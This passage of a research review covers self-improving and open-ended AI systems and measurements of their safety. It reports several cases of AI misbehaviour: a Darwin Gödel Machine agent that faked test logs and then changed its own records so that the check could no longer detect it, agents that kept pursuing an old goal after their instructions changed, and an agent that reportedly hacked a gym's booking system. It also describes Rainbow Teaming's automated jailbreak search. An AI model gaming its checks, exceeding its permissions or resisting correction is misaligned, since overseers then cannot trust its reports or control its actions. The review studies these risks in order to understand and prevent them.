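If training reaches an equilibrium, the agent's worst-case regret across all the environments the generator can make is as low as possible. In the 2020 experiments, agents trained this way also coped better with unfamiliar mazes than agents trained on random or worst-case mazes. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, extended the method to two-player games by choosing the environment and the opponent together. As training went on, the method chose racetracks with more sharp turns and laser-tag arenas with more walls.

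This kind of robustness depends on the reward. If the reward counts only reaching the exit, an agent that breaks every vase on the way can have zero regret. Breaking vases would then not lead the generator to select more mazes with vases.

Regret can also help people find weaknesses in a fully trained agent. Samvelyan divided a simulated football pitch into 160 areas and searched for situations in which TiZero, a strong football-playing agent, did worse than other agents would have. The search kept the worst situation found for each area and modified it to look for worse ones.

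Rainbow Teaming applies a similar search to language models, but selects prompts by how harmful the model's answers are. It keeps an archive with a place for each combination of features, such as a type of harm and a style of attack. One language model rewrites a stored prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge model decides whether the answer is more harmful than the answer to the prompt already in that place. In the original experiments, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against every model tested. Training a model on the prompts then made it safer without reducing its general capabilities. Samvelyan reports that the method helped test and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

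This search is useful for safety because its varied prompts show developers many weaknesses instead of many versions of one. But it can miss harms that the judge doesn't recognise or that fall outside the chosen categories.

### Choosing problems by interest

A generator can also produce endless trivial problems. An agent that has learned to collect one piece of wood could next learn to collect two, then three, and keep improving without learning anything important. OMNI, which Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune introduced in 2023, uses a language model to predict which of the available tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent can already do. It then favors interesting tasks on which the agent is making progress. In simulated worlds, agents trained this way learned more than agents given tasks chosen at random or by progress alone.

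OMNI-EPIC, which Faldor, Zhang, Cully and Clune introduced in 2024, also writes the tasks. A language model describes a new task, such as crossing an obstacle course, and writes code for the simulated world and the reward. A separate check rejects tasks too similar to those in the archive. If the agent fails a task, the system can propose an easier version. The system produced a varied series of tasks that adapted to what the agent had learned.

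A task can be interesting to many people and still be unsafe, such as a robot picking a lock or talking its way past a guard. A preference for novelty can even favor dangerous tasks, because they differ from the harmless ones already in the archive. Developers could ask the model to reject unsafe tasks, but they would have to test that criterion separately. OMNI-EPIC also writes a new reward for each task, and any of these rewards may contain a loophole like the one in Sims's walking experiment. A researcher can check one reward by watching what the agent does, but can't do this for thousands of them.

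### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Generating training environments is part of a more ambitious plan. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed an AI-generating algorithm that would produce AI at least as smart as humans while leaving as little as possible for people to design. It would learn how to structure neural networks and which algorithms to train them with, and it would generate the environments in which they learn. Clune cites Darwinian evolution, a simple process that produced the human mind, as evidence that this can work. Such an algorithm need not be open-ended, because it could stop once its AI passed a set test.

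Clune thought the approach carried its own dangers, including a sudden jump in ability. An experiment might achieve little until someone combined the right parts with enough computing power. A scientist might then start it, go to bed and wake up to find it had created sentient life. Clune thought this was unlikely to happen soon and expected warning signs, but also thought the first person to succeed might realise it only afterwards.

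Clune also thought the resulting AI would be less likely to share human values, because its makers would have less control than if they built it piece by piece. Competition like that in nature might produce intelligence quickly, but it could also produce violence and deception. Some organisations might use it anyway if they thought it was faster. The same concern applies to searches that aren't open-ended, since a competition that ends when its AI passes a test could also reward deception.

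### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Clune and his colleagues later built a system that carries out a small part of this plan. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a coding agent, which is a language model with tools for reading, writing and running code. Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine would need a proof before changing itself, but this system tests each change after making it. It repeats four steps:

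1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few working offspring are the most likely choices, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its earlier attempts at coding tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, which creates a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and then more if it does well enough.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

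After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These experiments date from 2025 and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, which are now old models, so the results are weak evidence of what such a system could achieve today.

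Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. In one version, the first agent made all the changes, so later gains in skill didn't contribute to further improvements, and progress soon slowed. Another version had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one bad change made later improvements harder. Both did worse than the full system. On SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents. A rule that accepted only improvements would have blocked that route, which gives developers a reason to resist strict checks on each change.

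Only the code around the model changed. The researchers froze the model's weights and chose the benchmark, and agents could not edit the rules for selecting parents and adding offspring to the archive. The successful changes included more precise editing tools and a step that made several attempts at a problem and picked the best. Like AlphaGo, the system kept searching for new ways to pursue a fixed objective.

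Replacing the model can greatly change an agent's performance even when its code stays the same. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 33.0% of a set of tasks with o3-mini and 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results of a safety test of the code with one model may therefore not apply after a developer switches to another.

Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark doesn't measure safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment over the generations. They also warn that self-modification could make the code too complex for people to understand. They ran the agents in a sandbox isolated from the rest of the computer, limited how long each could run, and monitored the code changes. They found no harmful or malicious behavior and are confident that their work was never unsafe, though they say scaled-up versions could be. But they tracked coding scores over the generations,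 not safety scores, so we can't tell from their results whether the agents gradually became less safe in ways that reviewers wouldn't notice.

### A false perfect score

One experiment did target a safety-related fault, in which the model sometimes faked the output of a tool it had not used. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary from the Tokyo company that helped develop the system, describes an agent that faked a log of successful software tests. The log became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its code as if it had passed the tests.

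Zhang and colleagues had the system try to fix this over 150 iterations. They scored each agent on three tasks, first on whether an automatic check found invented tool use and then on whether the agent consistently used real tools, with a maximum score of 2. One agent reached 1.67 by reducing the problem. Another reached 2 after only two modifications in its line of descent, but it left the fault in place and changed how it recorded its actions, so the check could no longer find the evidence of invented tool use.

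The researchers had told the agents not to alter that part of the records. They had also hidden the checking code, because agents gamed the score more often when they could see the code. Neither measure was enough, because the check relied on records that the agents could edit.

GenProg had shown the same weakness, since a candidate program could delete files its test relied on. The problem arises whenever a system can alter the evidence people use to judge it, whether or not the search is open-ended. Self-modification makes this harder to prevent because the system needs permission to edit much of its own code. A fixed model may also be able to change its test files, but developers can remove that access without ending the model's ability to improve.

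Sakana AI credits the archive with making the false score easy to catch. The archive recorded every change, so people could trace the agent's ancestry to the edit that had defeated the check. This partly answers Sheth and colleagues' worry that people cannot reconstruct how an open-ended system reached a result. But people could not have detected the cheating from the score alone, because the cheating solution ranked first, which also made that agent more likely to become a parent. They still had to read the code, which is much easier with two modifications than with thousands.

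### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine guides each agent's search for improvements with a fixed procedure designed for coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part performs tasks and another modifies the program, including its own code.

Hyperagents improved about as much as the earlier system on Polyglot. The researchers also ran them for 100 iterations on two other tasks at once. The median test score rose from 0 to 0.71 for predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and from 0.06 to 0.37 for designing rewards for a simulated robot. The starting score of 0 is misleading because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format, and part of the gain on paper prediction came from fixing that.

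Some hyperagents wrote tools to help with later improvements, such as a memory of what had worked and a score tracker. One also added a check for lopsided predictions. When an agent began accepting 99% of papers, with an accuracy of 49%, this check helped the system correct the bias and raise accuracy to 63%.

To test whether the improvement procedure itself had got better, the researchers gave evolved hyperagents a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Both they and the original agent scored 0 at first. The researchers then let each agent generate new graders for 50 iterations, without changing its improvement procedure. The evolved hyperagents produced graders with a median score of 0.63, while the original agent's best graders still had a median of 0. Transferring only the evolved improvement procedure gave almost the same result, 0.62.

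An evaluator who tested only how well the starting agents graded mathematics would have seen no difference between them. A test of a self-improving system's current ability can therefore miss how quickly its descendants will gain new abilities. Evaluators would also need to run the system in a sandbox for a while and test what it produces.

Progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations, so the experiment does not show runaway improvement. The original agent reached 0.61 when the researchers let it edit its own improvement procedure for 200 iterations. The evolved hyperagents reached 0.64, a difference that could be due to chance.

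The agents still run in a sandbox without general internet access, and the researchers still log and publish every code change. Agents still cannot edit the model, the evaluator or the task data, and they never see the final test tasks. But the researchers no longer control the procedure that guides each change, so reviewers have to consider how an agent will modify its successors as well as how it performs its own tasks. A harmful edit to the improvement procedure might leave the agent's score unchanged and cause a failure only several generations later. The archive would still contain that edit, but reviewers would have to trace the failure back to it.

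In the main experiments, agents also could not change how the system chose parents. Each agent's chance was proportional to

w = s / (1 + n), where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − m))).

Here a is the agent's score, m is the average of the top three scores, and n is the number of working offspring. Suppose an archive holds three agents with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which have four, one and no working offspring. Their chances of being chosen as a parent are about 22%, 38% and 40%, so the weakest agent is the most likely choice. This encourages exploration, but it also lets a flawed agent keep producing descendants after better ones have appeared.

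In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues started with random selection and let the agents rewrite the selection rule. The average test score was 0.49, compared with 0.43 for purely random selection and 0.53 for the researchers' own rule, though these differences could be due to chance. Giving a search control over its own settings can backfire. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which the mutation rate could itself evolve, and it fell to zero. This helped in the short run, because most mutations are harmful, but it prevented later adaptation.

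Zhang and colleagues say that keeping the selection and evaluation rules fixed makes the experiments safer but limits self-improvement, and they suggest letting future systems change both. They acknowledge that existing safeguards may become strained or infeasible as such systems grow more capable. An agent that can edit its own evaluation can lower the standard directly instead of finding a loophole. Developers would then need a separate test that the agent could not change, so part of the system would still have to stay fixed.

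## Measurements of safety in models and agents that keep changing

Some researchers expect continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after release, to make AI safer in some respects. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that an agent that learns from experience can adapt as the world changes, while a fixed system can become badly suited to it. They say such an agent could also notice that its behavior is causing people concern or distress, and change that behavior.

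The agent Silver and Sutton describe would learn mainly from measurements of the world instead of from human ratings of its answers. If a user wanted to get fitter, its reward might combine heart rate, sleep and step counts. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the system would adjust the reward to match. Silver and Sutton think people could correct a badly chosen reward this way, so that the reward of an agent making paperclips would change in response to people's concern before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They also expect physical experiments such as drug trials to slow self-improvement, because they take time.

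They concede that learning from experience will increase certain risks. Agents that act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and agents that learn less from human data may be harder to interpret. They also do not think that adjusting the reward guarantees alignment.

The argument depends on the agent learning the right lesson from what people tell it, and on people noticing the harm in time. An agent that strongly tends to preserve its goals would resist the correction. A fixed model can't learn from complaints, but its developer can, and can test a corrected version before releasing it. Silver and Sutton offer no measurements, but other researchers have since tested many models and agents before and after they changed.

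### Further training

Developers often fine-tune a general model, which means training it a little more for a particular job. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that this can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data are harmless. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reviews later work, which found that the effect depends on which harmless examples are used. Examples that look innocent to a person can weaken a model's safety if its internal representations of them are similar to those of harmful data.

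Researchers usually measure the damage to a model's safety by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes tests of two small models, from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families, after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. Both became substantially less safe, though the drop was smaller than after training on harmful data. The RefusalGuard method, which protects the parts of the model involved in refusing, prevented much of the loss while keeping mathematical performance competitive.

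Such losses may be reversible. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that steers it towards refusing. This would explain why refusals are fragile and why developers can recover them. Harmless training can also repair earlier damage. In one example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), such training lowered the misalignment score of a harmfully trained model's answer from 95 to 55, although the answer still relied on stereotypes.

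People chose the training data in these experiments, but *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that generate their own. The paper coined the term "misevolution" for harmful change caused by an agent's self-improvement, without an attacker. In one of the systems, Absolute Zero, a single model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. Every model tested was less safe after training on data it had generated, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Some were base models, which developers release before training them to refuse harmful requests, so they had less safety training to lose. But a Llama model that had received that training also became less safe.

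A drop in safety after one round of training doesn't show that harm builds up over many rounds, a distinction that *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* also stresses. Shao and colleagues came closer to showing a buildup. They tested two models every 10 steps during 200 steps of self-training and found that the share of safe responses trended downwards. An extra round of safety training raised one model's share from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

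### Memory, tools and workflows

An agent can become less safe even if its weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent work through software problems for three rounds and store the strategies it learned. Its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Afterwards, the agent neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining quarter of cases, so successful attacks increased less than the fall in refusals suggests.

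In another of their experiments, a simulated customer-service agent dealt with users for 100 rounds and remembered how they rated it. Its safety was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with high ratings, and its safety collapsed at round 60. User satisfaction is one of the signals that Silver and Sutton suggest for correcting an agent's reward, but here the agent learned from it to please customers at the company's expense. Complaints from the company might have corrected this, but only if someone had included them in the feedback.

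Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in which an agent's stored history made a bad action look successful. In one, a medical agent reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Across seven leading models, the average rate of such unsafe choices was 71.8%, compared with zero when the models had no memory. Telling agents to treat memories as references instead of rules reduced the rate to 51.4%. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the results show that memories can mislead an agent but don't measure how often its own experience would do so.

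Agents that write and reuse their own tools behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the tests on average. For example, an agent might write a tool for unpacking files and later use it on a malicious file without checking where the contents would go. This figure doesn't measure change from a starting point, and an agent that wrote a new tool for every task might do just as badly. Agents also rarely spotted malicious code in tools from the internet. The best model rejected only 7.28% of the malicious tools, though a prompt to check for safety raised this to 69.0%.

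The fourth pathway is the workflow, the series of steps an agent follows. An automated search improved a workflow for coding problems, and the final version made three attempts at each problem and combined them. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to prefer the most detailed attempt, which could also be the most harmful.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of memory more carefully. The researchers gave agents built on seven models only harmless tasks, such as navigating websites and doing household chores in a simulator. The agents stored what they learned and retrieved the most relevant items for each new task. The researchers then tested the agents with harmful requests. On all three safety benchmarks, every model had a higher attack success rate with the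 memories than without. On BrowserART, a benchmark of web tasks, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Longer prompts alone can make language models less reliable, so Zhao and colleagues also tried replacing the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART was 51% with memories and 38% with the extra instructions. Retrieving more memories also made agents less safe. The researchers think agents learn how to act from memories of completed tasks, but not when to refuse.

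Some of the apparent loss of safety was a gain in competence. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of these cases in the household tests, depending on the model, the earlier response had been safe only because the agent formatted its output wrongly and so failed the task. An agent that is harmless because it can't do a task may become dangerous as soon as it improves, even if it is no more willing to cause harm.

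Memories of refusing harmful requests limited the damage, but they also made agents refuse more harmless ones. An agent that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score, so developers have to measure how often agents refuse harmless requests as well as how often they comply with harmful ones.

### Code that a language model keeps rewriting

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct comparison between changing and fixed systems. (This team is not the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine.) The researchers started with small programs that correctly checked permissions before acting. They kept frozen copies of the originals while a language model with fixed weights repeatedly rewrote each program to run on fewer resources, under instructions to preserve all the permission rules.

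Suppose a full permission check takes 12 units of work, and looking up the version number of a user's access token takes 1. Running the full check for each of ten requests takes 120 units. A program can instead check once, save the answer, and look up only the version number for the other nine requests, which takes 21 units in total. This is safe as long as the version number changes whenever the permission does.

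After four generations, the researchers introduced a new rule. In one version of the experiment, a user's permission now also depended on another person's, but withdrawing that person's permission didn't change the user's version number. A program that relied on the saved answer would keep acting without permission. Until then, every program had needed to pass the full set of tests, but those tests didn't cover the new rule. This is an example of the outdated certification that Sheth and colleagues warned about.

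In the experiment, three models each edited 24 programs. Of the programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 became unsafe. Those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no unauthorised actions but tended to miss work they were allowed to do. Those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct, as did the frozen originals of all 72 programs.

The originals stayed correct because they called the permission service every time, and it applied the new rule. A fixed program that already used the shortcut would have failed too. In a separate experiment, the researchers added a requirement that broke every stored program, including the originals. The editing models repaired 23 of 24 programs within one generation and the last within two, whereas a frozen original would have stayed broken. Rewriting code can introduce a hidden assumption, but it can also help a system adapt, as Silver and Sutton expect.

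Repairs were easy to find even in the first experiment. When the editor kept revising the current program and used the new tests, no program was unsafe after the next generation. The problem persisted in systems that chose programs from an archive by their old test scores. Zhang and colleagues studied this using parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and OpenEvolve, another program that evolves code. In 22 of 48 runs, the system still chose an unsafe program after 100 rounds of editing, although the archive always contained a correct one.

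Re-testing the archived programs reduced the number of unsafe choices from 22 to zero on the original tests, which by then included the new rule. In some runs, the researchers also updated the scores partway through and let the search continue. On independent tests with new combinations of events, this left 3 of 48 programs unsafe, compared with 25 when the system kept the old scores. Updating scores helps only with failures that the tests can detect.

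Which programs developers re-test also matters. Checking only the program that the editor would revise next left the same 22 of 72 programs unsafe, because the system could still run a different one. Checking the program that the system would run removed all the unsafe choices on the original tests.

Unsafe programs could also survive under a common rule that keeps the current program running when neither it nor any proposed replacement passes the check. Detecting a fault then does not stop the faulty program. Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with one that restores the original program, using the same 42 faulty programs and the same proposed replacements. Whenever every option failed, the common rule left the faulty program running, while returning to the original restored safety.

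The starting point also affected repairs. Three editing models had six generations to fix the 42 programs. When they kept revising the faulty code, 14 programs remained unsafe, compared with only one when they revised the original. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired nearly all of them either way, so stronger editors may reduce this difference, but the system still needs safe code to run while they work.

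A larger experiment measured what these safeguards cost. It followed 288 runs under each set of rules for 12 generations:

| Safeguard | Runs ending with a fully correct program | Average saving in running costs |
|---|---|---|
| Partial tests at first, full tests from generation 4 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Blocking unauthorised actions as they happen | 253 | 47.9% |
| Full tests from the start | 288 | 43.4% |
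| Returning to an earlier version that passes current tests | 288 | 43.5% |

With the last safeguard, the system pauses if no earlier version passes. Blocking unauthorised actions prevented harm, but some programs had stopped doing work they were allowed to do. The savings exclude the cost of testing, which was greater than the savings if the system ran each version on only one batch of work. With either of the last two safeguards and 100 batches per version, total costs including testing were still 35% to 37% lower than those of the original programs.

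### Agents with unchanged weights

A model with fixed weights can still behave differently as a task goes on, because each new message changes the text it responds to. Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal over a long run. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *Inherited Goal Drift*, using a simulation where agents traded stocks for profit while messages urged them to favor companies with lower emissions. The drift score ranged from 0, when all the money was in stocks that fitted the goal, to 1, when none was.

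Apart from the older GPT-4o-mini, every model stayed at or near zero drift for 30 steps. The researchers also had models take over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted. Some models that had stayed on task in the first test, including Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then drifted further from the goal. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the experiments. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. But a self-improving agent often inherits its predecessor's records, and it could inherit drift along with them.

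The researchers also tried changing the agents' instructions after 15 steps, from maximising profit to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while a version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched to the new goal. Sticking to the original goal isn't always good, since people may need to correct an agent partway through its work.

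*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents increasingly broke their instructions when material around them appealed to values such as security or privacy. These appeals had a more consistent effect than the number of steps. The software around a model can also cause an agent to break its rules. Agents often summarise long conversations to save space, and *Governance Decay* (2026) shows that this can silently remove safety rules. Storing the rules separately preserves them with little overhead. Testing the model on short tasks would miss such failures.

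Incidents outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. In August 2026, *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) relayed an Australian Broadcasting Corporation report about a man who asked an OpenClaw agent running Claude to book a gym class. The agent found a flaw that let it book months further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another person from a waiting list without being asked. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) covered the same incident more cautiously.

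If the report is accurate, an ordinary request can lead an agent to harm a stranger. But one incident can't show how often this happens or whether learning made it more likely. To find out, someone would have to give the same request to a newly installed agent with no stored memories and repeat the test many times.

### How far the comparisons reach

Most studies of training and memory compare a system with its own starting point. This is a reasonable substitute for a frozen control if the tests stay the same, because a fixed copy should score about the same later. But it cannot show how a fixed system would perform if its environment changed. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing the rules and running frozen originals alongside the evolving programs.

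Many of the studies measure refusals or successful harmful requests, which reveal little about an agent's goals. An agent that refuses less may simply have become more obedient. Zhang and colleagues measured unauthorised actions. Menon and colleagues measured whether agents pursued an assigned goal, but did not let the agents improve themselves. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent is the closest example of self-improvement changing what an agent pursues, but it comes from a small simulation.

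The results may not carry over to larger systems or longer periods. Zhao and colleagues followed agents for at most 800 steps. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the original program and the tests were correct, and they kept the editing model fixed. They also evolved the instructions and conversation history of airline and retail assistants. The assistants proposed unauthorised actions in 16 of 168 tests at the start and 14 of 168 after six generations of cost-cutting, so there was no sign that they had become less safe.

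An editing model's result on one task also does not reliably predict what it will do on another. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the archive experiment with Casbin, a widely used permission system, only Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs stayed unsafe. A developer would need to run an unchanged copy of its original system alongside the current one to learn whether the changes had made the system less safe.
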